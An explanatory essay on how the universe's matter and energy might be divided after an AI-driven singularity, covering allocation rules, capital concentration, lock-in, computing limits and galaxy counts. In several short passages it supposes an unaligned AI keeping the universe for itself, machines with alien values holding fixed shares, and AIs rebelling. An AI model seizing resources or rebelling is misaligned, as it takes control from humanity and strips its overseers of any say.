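# Who would get what after a singularity: dividing the universe's resources, and whether early contributors would get too much

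## Why the division could be permanent, and four rules for making it

If very capable AI lets people settle space and run minds on computers, somebody will end up controlling the matter and energy there, and the supply is finite. Several writers think the first division of these resources after a singularity could be permanent. They disagree about who should get what, and in particular about whether people who were early (founders, investors, engineers, safety researchers, or everyone alive at the time) would get more than is fair.

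Claims on space could go to the owners of today's assets in proportion to what they own. The world's assets came to roughly $500 trillion in early 2026, and the reachable universe (the galaxies that a probe leaving now at close to light speed could ever reach) contains about 20 billion times the ordinary matter in the Milky Way. On those figures, every $25,000 in assets would bring one galaxy share, a claim on as much ordinary matter as the Milky Way holds. A nurse with $25,000 in a pension fund would get one galaxy share, and an AI founder with $100 billion in company stock would get four million. A person born in 2150 would get whatever an older relative chose to leave them, which might be nothing. If the eight billion people now alive split everything equally instead, the nurse and the founder would get two and a half galaxy shares each, and the person born in 2150 would still depend on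 gifts.

No such scheme exists, but people discuss it in earnest. Simon Lermen, who doubts that property rights would survive a singularity, complains in *On Owning Galaxies* that serious people expect to swap their OpenAI shares for moons and galaxies. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040, has a supplement on governing space. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team left the galaxy auctions out of the main text because it feared putting off policymakers in Washington.

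### Singularity, superintelligence, alignment

A singularity is a period in which AI far surpasses human ability, and technology and the economy change faster than people can follow. Economists now take a milder version of the idea seriously. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) describes a statement signed in July 2026 by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates. They wrote that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and bring a larger transformation than the Industrial Revolution in far less time. They were concerned about jobs and living standards on Earth, while the debate about dividing galaxies extends the same expectation much further.

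Superintelligence is AI much more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, including the design of probes, factories and better AI. Aligned AI reliably does what its makers or humanity intend. An AI that serves the founder would divide the universe as the founder wished, while one that serves humanity as a whole might divide it differently. An AI that serves neither might keep the universe for itself.

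### Why old fortunes faded and new ones might not

Knowing who was rich a thousand years ago helps very little in guessing who is rich today, which is a little surprising if one considers only compound interest. Suppose machines, land and buildings produce everything and nobody works. If every family reinvests all its income, a family that owns 1 per cent of the capital still owns 1 per cent a thousand years later. If some families save less, those that save more pull ahead. At a 5 per cent return, a family that reinvests everything multiplies its capital about 130-fold in a century, while a family that spends half its income multiplies it about 12-fold.

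History has not worked this way, mostly because the most valuable resource has been people, and the owners of fortunes have never controlled the next generation of people for long. Each generation brings its own capacity to work, which owners of capital have to pay for. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), an essay by an economist and a podcast host, gives the example of a worker with two hands, who gets little from a third hammer. So when the rich accumulate capital, each extra unit earns less, and wages rise. In developed countries, owners of capital have historically taken between 20 and 40 per cent of national income, and labour the rest.

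Robots that need no workers would break this pattern. An extra robot would stay useful no matter how many there already were, so the owners' share of income would climb towards 100 per cent and people could no longer work their way up from nothing. Trammell and Patel conclude that unless governments redistribute heavily, nearly everything would end up with whoever is richest when the change comes, or their heirs, and within that group, with those who save most and invest best for the long run.

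The argument needs labour to stop being a bottleneck, and that is less certain than it sounds. Trammell himself points out, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, that some goods are "human-intrinsic": the buyer wants a human to supply them. Sport and live performance are the obvious candidates, and some nursing may be another. What matters is how people spend their money once the machine version is cheap. If most of them settle for the machine, wages shrink to a sliver of total income. If they pour their growing fortunes into human care and human company, the nurse's trade keeps a real share. (Even in the bad case the nurse might live very well by today's standards. The worry is about shares of the total.)

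Death has also broken up many fortunes. Founders die, their heirs spend the money or want different things, and institutions drift from their founders' aims. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that technology could stop death from doing this. Digital minds, meaning AIs or copies of human brains running on computers, do not age. Medicine might stop ageing in biological people too, and owners who chose to die could design successors with exactly their own values. In MacAskill's example, a Stalin able to upload his mind in the 1950s could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, and his regime would have avoided a succession crisis.

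Owners would still need somebody to enforce their claims, and AI may be able to do this indefinitely, which no court or army has managed. In MacAskill's proposal, roughly, a dominant power trains an AI to uphold a particular constitution, which could well include a register of who owns which star systems, and puts it in charge of the police and military robots. The power stores copies of the AI in several places so that no single accident destroys it, and occasionally reloads the original to check that the working copies still interpret the rules the same way. Two rival powers could use the same method to bind themselves to a treaty, provided each can verify what the other's machines will do.

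The distance between galaxies makes enforcement difficult. If an aggressor conquers a settled galaxy, the neighbours may not hear of it for millions of years, too late to send help. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers one remedy, an enforcing AI aboard every probe from launch. Distance may also work in the owners' favour. MacAskill thinks star systems could prove far easier to defend than to attack. If so, whoever holds them first can keep them, whether they got there before anyone else, bought them at auction or received them under some more principled scheme. Later trades and gifts would change who owns what, but they would start from that first allocation.

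Settlement could also begin relatively soon. MacAskill thinks that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small probes at near light speed to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. In a companion piece, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) begins within ten years at over one in three.

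Lock-in usually means an arrangement that nobody can change any more. MacAskill also wants the word to cover arrangements that the people in power could change but never will, and these may be more likely.

The forum essay *Until the Stars Burn Out* points out, though, that even a tiny yearly chance of collapse limits how long a lock-in can be expected to last. If the chance is *k* in every year, the expected lifetime is 1/*k* years. A chance of one in a million gives a million years, in which a probe would get less than halfway to the Andromeda galaxy, some 2.5 million light-years away.

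But *k* need not stay the same. MacAskill describes a government that secures itself for ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, and uses those twenty to secure forty. If the yearly chance of collapse begins at one in a thousand and halves every century, the yearly chances add up to about 0.2 over the entire future, which gives the government roughly an 82 per cent chance of never falling. Nobody knows which of these assumptions about *k* is closer to the truth. MacAskill is not confident that the enabling events will happen, only that they are likely enough to plan for. Even a lock-in of a million years would cover the time when the first probes leave and the first owners stake their claims.

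### Hubinger's four rules

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has listed four rules by which humanity might divide its resources if the singularity goes well.

- By control of existing resources. Whoever controls resources now, AI systems above all, receives future resources in proportion. In a rougher version, each party's share matches the power it could bring to a fight.
- Equally among people now alive. Every living human gets the same share.
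- By whatever does the most good. Aligned AI takes charge of everything and puts it where it produces the most value, with no special regard for people who already exist.
- By past social value. After the singularity someone works out how much good each person did beforehand and sets the shares to match. This is a retroactive reward, one settled after the fact for something done earlier without a contract.

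The founder's four million galaxy shares came from the rule of control, and the two and a half apiece came from the rule of equality. Under the rule of most good, neither the founder nor the nurse has a claim just for having been there, and the person born in 2150 has no weaker a claim than either. Past social value is the hardest to put a number on. The founder might receive an enormous share or none, depending on whether the company had made the singularity safer or more dangerous. The nurse would get some credit for years of looking after patients, and the person born in 2150 would come too late to earn anything.

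Hubinger thinks people with an aligned superintelligence should just ask it what to do, and he would not want it to apply any of the four rules as they stand. He discusses them anyway because people who think about the division beforehand will behave differently depending on which rule they expect. Someone who expects control to decide the division has a reason to buy AI stock or get personal control over AI systems, while someone who expects past social value to be rewarded has a reason to do something useful. Hubinger says he sometimes thinks about this, and he suspects many others do too, without spelling it out, when they build up wealth or wonder what their "impact certificates" (tradable claims to the credit for a good deed) might one day be worth.

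There is some sign that expectations already work this way. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a July 2026 reply to *Plan A*, points to current jokes about escaping the "permanent underclass". It argues that if people believe they will keep for ever whatever they hold when advanced AI arrives, it makes sense for each of them to grab as much as possible first, by reckless bets if necessary, and to fight any safety measure that delays the payout. Jokes are thin evidence of what people do with their money, but the reasoning behind them is easy to follow. According to the same essay, the *Plan A* supplement also raises the worry that people who expect bargaining power to settle the shares will spend the crucial years competing for position.

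### Three ways of being early, three senses of "unfair"

People can be early by owning, by helping, or just by being alive at the time. An investor who bought shares in an AI company and did nothing else was early by owning, while a safety researcher who turned down stock was early by helping. The founder was probably early in both ways. Leaving aside any pension, the nurse was early only by being alive, though a nurse who once posted medical advice on a public forum may have helped a little if an AI company trained a model on it. The term "early contributor" covers owners and helpers, but not people who were only alive at the time.

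The rule for dividing resources determines which kind of earliness earns someone a share. Owning earns a share if shares depend on control, and helping does if they depend on past social value. Equal division requires only being alive. If resources go where they would do the most good, none of these counts in itself.

"Unfair" is just as ambiguous. It can mean undeserved. Trammell and Patel remark that in a fully automated economy income would have almost nothing to do with merit, and *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects to fixing shares permanently by who happened to be rich in the decade when advanced AI arrived. "Unfair" can also mean unequal, which is a complaint about the size of the gap, whatever its cause. The founder's four million galaxy shares and the nurse's one would be unequal even if the founder had earned them all.

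It can also mean imposed without consent. The AI Futures Project warns that even if the AI companies succeed in aligning their systems, a tiny group, possibly one person, could for some months control the world's only superintelligences and have options that amount to taking over the world. If that group then gave every living person an identical share, the division would be equal among the living, but nobody outside the group would have had any say in it. If everyone alive had instead agreed to enter a lottery, the winners would hold far more than the losers and deserve none of it, but the outcome would not have been forced on anyone who entered, though the person born in 2150 could not have agreed to it.

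## How much computation there is before heat death

The nurse's one galaxy and the founder's four million are claims on matter. Once minds run on computers, matter is mainly useful for computing. Most of today's shortages come from a lack of labour, machines or know-how, which a superintelligence with automated factories could supply, and nobody would need a galaxy to be well fed and well housed. The forum essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that goods and services would then stop being a useful measure of wealth, because the only long-run limits would be the available matter, the speed of light and the accelerating expansion of the universe. Better designs would get more computation out of each kilogram, but only up to a physical limit. Past that limit, a mind can grow or multiply only by using matter that another mind could have used.

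Computers use up negentropy, the usable order in things like a charged battery or a hot star surrounded by cold space. If the star's heat spreads evenly into its surroundings, the energy is still there, but no engine or computer can run on it. Heat death is the far-future state in which this has happened everywhere.

### Landauer's limit

Erasing one bit of information costs at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

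where *E* is the energy, in joules, that ends up as waste heat. *T* is the temperature, in kelvin, of whatever absorbs the heat. *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, which converts temperature into energy. The last factor, ln 2 (about 0.69), is there because a bit has two possible values. Before the erasure the bit could hold either value, and afterwards it holds a known one. The lost uncertainty has to turn up somewhere else as disorder, usually as heat.

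Space is full of faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, now at 2.7 K. At that temperature, erasing one bit takes about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules, so one joule is enough for about 4 × 10²² erasures. The radiation cools as the universe expands, but only to a minimum temperature, because accelerating expansion produces very weak radiation of its own. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, put this minimum at 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K and expect the universe to reach it in about 1.4 trillion years. Erasing one bit would then take 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules.

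A reversible computer can avoid most erasures. It keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs its steps backwards, which in principle dissipates no energy. But it still has to erase bits when it needs blank memory or corrects an error, and over very long periods errors are certain. Every civilisation has a finite stock of negentropy and the temperature never reaches zero, so each can make only a finite number of erasures.

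### Does it pay to wait for a colder universe?

Sandberg and his co-authors suggested that we see no aliens because advanced civilisations are asleep, saving their energy until the universe is colder. Today's temperature of 2.7 K is about 10³⁰ times the final temperature, so a joule saved until the end would allow 10³⁰ times as many erasures as a joule used now. By this calculation, the mass of the Earth, used at the end, would support more computation than burning the whole observable universe today.

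They also showed that the full 10³⁰-fold gain would be hard to achieve, because very cold objects lose heat extremely slowly. A civilisation that used the ordinary matter of a whole supercluster of galaxies near the final temperature could manage 10¹¹⁵ erasures, but it would have to pause for 100 quadrillion years after each one. The version they call more realistic runs at 10⁻⁸ K, a temperature the universe will reach in about 270 billion years. Below that temperature, quantum effects cause more errors than heat does, so further cooling helps little. At 10⁻⁸ K the civilisation could manage 10⁹³ erasures, against roughly 10⁸⁵ with the same matter at 2.7 K, a gain of only a few hundred million times.

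Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, think the argument for sleeping fails at an earlier step, where it assumes that waste heat has to go into the background radiation. Suppose a civilisation has two large tanks of gas, one hot and one cold. An engine running between them can power the erasures and push the resulting disorder into the colder tank until the tanks reach the same temperature. The number of bits erased depends only on how far from equilibrium the tanks were at the start, because one bit of negentropy erases one bit of error. The temperature of the sky doesn't affect that number, so the civilisation gains nothing by waiting.

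The present universe is full of such tanks: stars, planets and gas clouds. (Sandberg and colleagues mention in a footnote that giant black holes are already far colder than the background radiation and might serve as heat sinks. By the standard formula, one with a billion times the Sun's mass has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ K.) Landauer's limit still holds under this reply, but a civilisation doesn't have to wait a trillion years to start computing. It loses something by starting early only if it releases its waste heat into space while the background radiation is still warm.

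There is still a bonus for patience, but it comes at the very end. Once a civilisation controls all the matter it can get and has brought it to a single temperature, the difference between that matter and the cooling sky is its last resource. For a store of matter at temperature *T*ᴿ under a sky at temperature *T*, Bennett and colleagues show that the number of erasures is proportional to

*T*ᴿ/*T* − 1 − ln(*T*ᴿ/*T*)

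If the matter is ten times as warm as the sky, this comes to 6.7. Waiting until the matter is a thousand times as warm raises it to 992, about 150 times as much. An owner who takes the 6.7 and then uses each small later drop in temperature as it happens gains almost nothing more, because the gain from each small drop is proportional to the square of its size.

Even at that stage, an owner could put off the wait by enclosing patches of the background radiation in insulated containers and using them as extra tanks. The containers need matter, though it can be cold and inert. The reply therefore gives civilisations less reason to sleep and more reason to grab matter, since even matter with no usable energy would be worth owning. Bennett and colleagues are unsure whether the late bonus would hold up in a more realistic model of the expanding universe, and the factor of 10³⁰ is best treated as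 an upper limit that nobody would get near.

### Four billion galaxies or twenty billion?

The expansion of space is speeding up, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach the more distant galaxies. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the edge of what we can still affect at 16.5 billion light-years. Ord multiplies the volume inside that edge by a recent estimate of the density of galaxies, gets 17.5 billion galaxies, and rounds up to 20 billion because the density is uncertain. That is less than 5 per cent of the galaxies we can currently see.

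The other common figure, about 4 billion galaxies, comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg 2013), which gives 4.13 billion. The paper assumes that probes leave at 99 per cent of light speed and then coast. Expansion slows a coasting probe, so it gets only 13.3 billion light-years out, and a sphere of that radius has a little over half the volume of Ord's. The paper also counts only "bright" galaxies, with fewer than half as many per unit of volume as in Ord's estimate. Multiplying 4.13 billion by 1.9 for the volume and by 2.3 for the density gives about 18 billion, which is close to Ord's count.

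Neither is a count of Milky Way-sized galaxies, since galaxies vary hugely in size. Sandberg and colleagues list the reachable mass by type, and scaling their list up to Ord's sphere gives about 6.5 × 10⁵¹ kilograms of ordinary matter. A twenty-billionth of that is the mass of 160 billion Suns, which roughly matches the Milky Way including its gas, so "20 billion Milky Way masses" is about right. But only about 5 per cent of this matter is in stars, so a galaxy share contains far fewer stars than the Milky Way. About 93 per cent is gas spread thinly between the galaxies, which Ord thinks may be impossible to use.

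All of this depends heavily on how fast probes can travel. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes could reach 762 million galaxies if launched at 80 per cent of light speed, and 116 million if launched at 50 per cent. At the slower speed, there would be one bright galaxy for every 69 people now alive.

Distance also limits what an owner can do with a galaxy. According to Ord, a probe could reach about 2 billion galaxies and still send something home, but one that went further could never report back. In about 150 billion years, expansion will have cut off every group of galaxies from every other, leaving people in our own group with its 55 galaxies. The nearby Virgo cluster, which gravity will hold together, has about 1,000, and some clusters are larger. The founder therefore could not use four million galaxy shares as a single estate for long.

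An owner could try to bring distant matter home before the separation. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that this might multiply the mass of a supercluster by about 2,700, but would burn more than 90 per cent of the reachable matter along the way. This assumes that every kind of matter can serve as fuel. An owner who couldn't bring the matter home would have to send copies or trusted agents to it, and would eventually lose touch with all of them.

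### One person's equal share

Suppose resources are split equally and probes travel at close to light speed. The nurse gets two and a half galaxy shares, with the same mixture of stars, planets and gas as everyone else's. The nurse's stars would weigh about 4.5 × 10⁴⁰ kilograms, which is 45 billion stars if the average star has half the Sun's mass. The planets and other solid matter would weigh about ten trillion times as much as Earth.

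The estimate of 45 billion stars per person is fairly cautious. Ord estimates that the whole affectable universe contains 10²¹ to 10²³ stars, which is between 125 billion and 12 trillion per person.

Over its lifetime a star turns less than 0.1 per cent of its mass into light. Matter dropped into a black hole heats up as it spirals in and radiates away 5.7 per cent of its mass. If the nurse could feed all 45 billion stars, but not the gas, into black holes, the yield would be about 2.3 × 10⁵⁶ joules.

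How long this would run one human-sized mind depends on the computer's efficiency. A human brain uses about 20 watts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that it performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second. The table covers two cases, a computer that uses as much power as a brain and one that erases one bit per operation at exactly Landauer's limit.

| How the mind runs | Power in watts | Years of experience |
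|---|---|---|
| Like a human brain | 20 | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| At Landauer's limit, 2.7 K | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁵⁴ |
| At Landauer's limit, 10⁻⁸ K | 10⁻¹⁴ | 8 × 10⁶² |
| At Landauer's limit, final temperature | 3 × 10⁻³⁶ | 3 × 10⁸⁴ |

The last row is arithmetic and nothing more. If each erasure needs a pause of 100 quadrillion years, one second of thought takes 10³⁴ years, by which time the atoms in the computer may have decayed. (The pause is the one for a machine the size of a supercluster, and a smaller machine would cool even more slowly.)

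The first row is more informative because it doesn't assume exotically low temperatures, yet the nurse still has far more time than matter may last. To use up the stars within 10³⁴ years, the nurse would have to run about 36 trillion minds at once. So nobody with an equal share would run short while living as one ordinary-sized person. The limit would matter to people who want to exist as very many minds or as a very large one, and perhaps to those who hope that more resources will give them a longer life.

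### What a year of delay costs

About three galaxies slip out of reach every year. As a fraction that is one part in five billion, and each living person's portion of it is about nine stars out of the 45 billion. Ord works out the loss for longer delays:

- a million years: 0.02 per cent
- 100 million years: 2 per cent
- a billion years: 20 per cent
- ten billion years: 80 per cent

He sees little reason to rush. Waiting a year to launch the probes is worthwhile if it makes them faster by one part in five billion, or improves the odds of surviving until launch by as much.

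Bostrom's paper gives the loss in lives, which looks much more alarming. He supposes that each of the 10¹³ stars in a supercluster could power computers doing 10⁴² operations per second. At 10¹⁷ operations per second per mind, that is enough for 10³⁸ human minds at a time. If a life lasts a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. Bostrom still concludes that preventing extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of years or decades removes a tiny fraction of the lives they could support, while extinction removes all of them. He reckons that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Ord's figures support this, since the reachable volume takes about 50 million years to shrink by 1 per cent.

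Bostrom counts the energy lost as starlight goes unused. If owners can eventually convert mass into energy, this loss matters very little, because stars keep more than 99.9 per cent of their mass while they shine. By Sandberg and colleagues' figures, we lose about 3,000 times as much in a year from galaxies moving out of our reach as from unused starlight.

The case for patience assumes that a life in the far future counts as much as a life today. A thirty-year delay would waste almost none of the universe's resources, but a sixty-year-old nurse could die before it ended.

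### From the last stars to the last black holes

Most of these dates come from Ord and from Sandberg and colleagues. The two black hole dates follow from the standard formula for black hole evaporation.

| Years from now | What happens |
|---|---|
| 150 billion | Groups of galaxies lose contact with one another |
| 1.4 trillion | The background radiation reaches its final temperature |
| 1 to 100 trillion | New stars stop forming; the smallest existing ones burn for trillions of years |
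| 10¹⁹ | Galaxies have broken up, with most stars flung out and the rest inside black holes |
| 10³⁴ or later | Protons decay, if they decay at all |
| 2 × 10⁶⁷ | A black hole with the Sun's mass has evaporated |
| 2 × 10⁹⁴ | A black hole a billion times heavier has evaporated |

The last two rows differ so much because a black hole's evaporation time is proportional to the cube of its mass, as *The lifetime of white hole remnants is $M^5$* (2025) notes. A black hole a billion times heavier lasts 10²⁷ times as long. Black holes would therefore be the last large stores of energy, and an owner could draw energy from their faint radiation long after the stars had gone out.

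Proton decay is the biggest unknown here. Physicists have never observed it and have only a lower limit on how long protons last. If protons decay, all ordinary matter will eventually disintegrate, including computers. If they don't, white dwarfs, the dense remnants that most stars leave behind, might still disappear. *The Gravitational Demise of Cold Degenerate Stars* describes small black holes forming inside them and then evaporating, so that the star slowly loses its mass.

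An older estimate put the lifetime of white dwarfs at up to 10¹¹⁰⁰ years. *An upper limit to the lifetime of stellar remnants from gravitational pair production* (2024) argues that they evaporate even without proton decay or internal black holes. It proposes that a star's gravity creates pairs of particles out of empty space, much as a black hole's does, and that this uses up the star in a finite time. If that is right, solid matter has a finite lifetime even if protons never decay. The nurse's share would still contain the same number of joules, but there would be less time to use them.

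### If dark energy is fading

Nearly everything above assumes that dark energy, whatever is driving the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant strength. That has become less certain since Ord wrote. In March 2025 the team behind DESI, an instrument on a telescope in Arizona, published an analysis of nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars and found hints that dark energy is weakening. Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě* gives the strength of the evidence in sigmas, which measure how unlikely a result would be by chance. The usual threshold for a discovery is 5 sigma. DESI's data alone reach 2.3 sigma. Adding data on the background radiation raises this to 3.1, and adding supernovas as well gives 2.8 to 4.2, depending on the catalogue.

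The 2026 results are mixed on whether dark energy is constant. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) reports that one result moved part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy. *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) covers a new catalogue that favours dark energy that changes over time. The analysis of DESI's full five years of data should come in 2027.

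A modest weakening of dark energy would change little. The outcome depends on *w*, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density, which is −1 if dark energy is constant. Ord explains that as long as *w* stays between −1 and −1/3, expansion keeps accelerating and the number of reachable galaxies stays finite. If *w* settles above −1/3, the limit disappears and probes could in principle keep reaching new galaxies for ever. Most matter may have decayed by the time they arrive, though, so they might find little of use. They would also eventually meet other expanding civilisations, and humanity's borders with them would determine how much it had to divide.

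In that case there might also be no lowest temperature. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that a civilisation could sleep for ever longer periods and think ever more slowly, so that a finite store of energy would last for infinitely many thoughts. Ord thinks this might just be possible if *w* is above −1/3. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, consider eternal life implausible in any universe.

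Changes in dark energy could also leave less to share. If *w* fell below −1, expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling 2026) mentions a remote possibility that expansion reverses and the universe collapses. Either could happen long before the last black holes evaporate, and owners who had saved their shares for a colder age would lose whatever they had not used.

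## Division by ownership and power

Hubinger thinks resources would be divided roughly this way if nobody chose a rule for dividing them. Companies would keep control of their AI systems, the profits would go to the shareholders, and the shareholders would pay for the probes. Under each of his other rules, somebody would have to take resources from people who already hold them or expect to.

### Why let existing claims stand?

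Registers, contracts and courts already settle who owns a share in an AI company, and people with quite different ideas of justice abide by the result. A nurse's pension invested in the company is the same kind of claim as the founder's stock. People could launch the first probe without first agreeing on what makes a life worth living or how much good a nurse has done. Owners could also trade, so someone with no interest in distant galaxies could sell the claim to someone who wants it and buy a house by the sea.

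Stable ownership also helps keep the peace. Guive Assadi makes this point in *The case for AI property rights*, which argues for letting AIs own property so that they have something to lose by rebelling. Seizing property is unattractive even when it would be easy, because everyone fears being next once it becomes normal. If a coalition took the founder's four million galaxy shares, each member would have reason to fear that the others might take theirs.

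There is a blunter argument from peace for matching shares to military strength. Suppose two powers could fight over the universe, the stronger would win with a probability of 60 per cent, and the war would destroy a tenth of everything. By fighting, the stronger can expect 54 per cent of the original total and the weaker 36. The stronger will therefore refuse an equal split, but both would do better than war under any split that gives the stronger between 54 and 64 per cent. If the war would destroy more than a sixth of everything, even an equal split would be safe. So the powerful may need concessions, though not necessarily shares in exact proportion to their power. (None of this helps the nurse, who has a pension and no army.)

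Investors, too, need a reason to pay for AI, and the usual one is that they can keep the proceeds. Those proceeds probably don't have to include galaxies. Scott Alexander recalls in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* that OpenAI once capped its investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. People invested anyway, although one investor later said that OpenAI's backers would welcome a simpler structure without the cap. Trammell and Patel add that once machines do all the work, nobody will need high rewards to work hard or start a company. Owners who expected to lose their capital would still save less, which would slow economic growth. That could matter a good deal to people alive at the time, but it would hardly affect the number of galaxies available, since a year's delay would reduce it by one part in five billion.

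An authority strong enough to take the founder's galaxies could also take everyone else's. Such an authority may be unnecessary if owners are even slightly generous. By giving away one of four million galaxy shares, the founder could provide everyone alive with at least two stars, even though a share is mostly thin gas and has far fewer stars than the Milky Way.

But owners might not keep giving. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, describe a "philanthropic equilibrium" in which robot owners cooperate with one another only as long as each makes a yearly transfer to everyone else. A shock or a renegotiation among the owners could end it, and they know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

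### Christiano's model of machine intelligence and capital

Existing claims might grow or shrink even if everyone left them alone. In *Machine intelligence and capital*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano starts from a very simple model in which they stay the same size. He tracks the resources controlled by different values rather than by different people. By his definition, a set of values, such as a moral theory or one person's self-interest, controls a resource if someone is using the resource to serve those values.

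The model works like the economy without workers, in which a family that started with 1 per cent of the capital and reinvested everything still owned 1 per cent a thousand years later. Whoever controls today's resources controls what people make from them, so if everyone reinvested everything, the shares would never change. But some people spend, so their share shrinks until those with the most patient values control nearly everything, after which the shares stay the same.

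Christiano calls this naive and "empirically untenable". If it were true, patient investors would already dominate the world economy and savings rates would be close to 100 per cent. He gives four reasons why it fails today, and thinks machine intelligence could reverse each of them.

| Why a 1 per cent share shrinks today | What machine intelligence could change |
|---|---|
| Nobody can fix the values of the next generation | Owners can probably choose the values of new machines |
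| 1 per cent of capital earns only about 0.3 per cent of world output, because most output goes to wages | An owner of 1 per cent of everything also owns 1 per cent of the machine workers, and collects their earnings |
| Governments tax or confiscate large fortunes | Machines that share the owner's values may gain political representation and oppose this |
| Owners die, and their successors have slightly different aims | A machine with exactly the owner's values can manage the fortune, and copies of it can carry on indefinitely |

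The point about wages is weaker than it looks. Even today, an owner who reinvested every cent could keep up with the growth of capital, because most people spend most of what they earn. Taxes, death and extravagant heirs probably stop this from happening more often. The political point seems the weakest part of the reversal. Voters would have to let a founder's machines vote, knowing the machines would side with the founder. Until they do, voters can keep taxing the founder.

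Christiano also considers luck. If accidents destroy some resources, the whole world grows a little more slowly. If one owner's losses are another's windfalls, the windfalls will usually go to machines that have owners, and someone who owns 1 per cent of everything owns 1 per cent of those machines. This argument assumes that the owner holds a share of everything, so a founder whose whole fortune is in one company can still lose it.

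He expects this outcome but says he isn't recommending it. He thinks the conclusion is plausible but far from certain, and worries that machines with alien values, rather than people, might end up with the fixed shares.

### How shares drift apart

A share of the world's wealth changes according to

share after *t* years = share now × *e*^((*r* − *g*)*t*)

Here *r* is the yearly growth rate of the holding, after the owner's spending, taxes and fees, and *g* is the growth rate of all wealth together. A holding that grows one percentage point faster than the total for 100 years multiplies its share by *e*, about 2.7. One that grows a point slower keeps 37 per cent of its share. (No share can exceed 100 per cent. As a fortune approaches that, its own growth pulls *g* up towards *r*.)

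Small differences in saving rates matter far more when returns are high. Suppose two families start equally rich, and one reinvests all its income while the other reinvests 80 per cent. At a 5 per cent return, their growth rates differ by one percentage point, and the first family takes a century to become 2.7 times as rich as the second. At a 100 per cent return, which a fully automated economy might reach, it takes five years.

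The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality keeps growing unless wars, spendthrift heirs or heavy taxes interrupt it, because the rich save more than the poor and earn better returns. In "Capital in the 22nd Century", Trammell and Patel say he was wrong about the past, when a surplus of capital such as hammers made each extra unit worth less, but probably right about a future with robots.

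Trammell and Patel measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The richest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of those shares and the poorest half own 1 per cent. Poorer households hold much of their wealth in inexpensive homes, which would be of little use for robot factories. If work stopped paying, and everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks, Trammell and Patel guess that the coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. The highest income coefficient recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

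Equal returns are unlikely, because only large investors can buy into many of the fastest-growing companies. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent now. For example, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures has invested about $1 billion since 2023 in Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* puts the reported value of that stake at $14 billion just before the public could buy shares.

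New fortunes displace old ones today because founders and early employees keep much of what a new company earns. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop once the entrepreneurs are machines that people own and inherit. Poor countries would also lose their way of catching up, which has been to import machines for underused workers to operate. A family that spent its capital would have no wages to rebuild it with.

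How people invest also affects who ends up with the most. Trammell and Patel use the Kelly rule, which gives the stake that makes the logarithm of an investor's wealth grow fastest on average. For a bet that pays even money and wins 60 per cent of the time, the best stake is 20 per cent of one's wealth, and a typical fortune then grows by about 2 per cent a round. Someone who stakes half their wealth each time typically loses about 3 per cent a round, even though the odds are in their favour. If everyone saves equally and has the same opportunities, people who invest roughly by the Kelly rule almost certainly end up with nearly everything, though they would also need some way to stop their heirs from behaving differently.

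### What would a galaxy cost?

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, tentatively guesses that an average galaxy would sell at auction for the equivalent of $250 to $25,000 invested in the stock market today.

The upper figure is the price used for galaxy shares so far. Dividing $500 trillion of assets by 20 billion Milky Way masses gives $25,000 per Milky Way mass. This assumes that the galaxies together are worth as much as everything people own now. If only the $260 trillion of investable assets counts, the price falls to $13,000.

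Kwa bases his lower limit on political risk. If the galaxies sold for less than 1 per cent of world assets, or $5 trillion in total ($250 for each of 20 billion galaxies), he expects that whoever held power a thousand years later would call the auction unfair and reverse the sales, or shoot down the owners' probes. Between the two limits, the price depends on buyers' preferences. Some would value a galaxy 10 billion light-years away almost as much as a near one, while people living traditional lives on Earth might not care about either. If owners wanted to keep exchanging messages with their galaxies, few galaxies would be close enough, and those would cost more.

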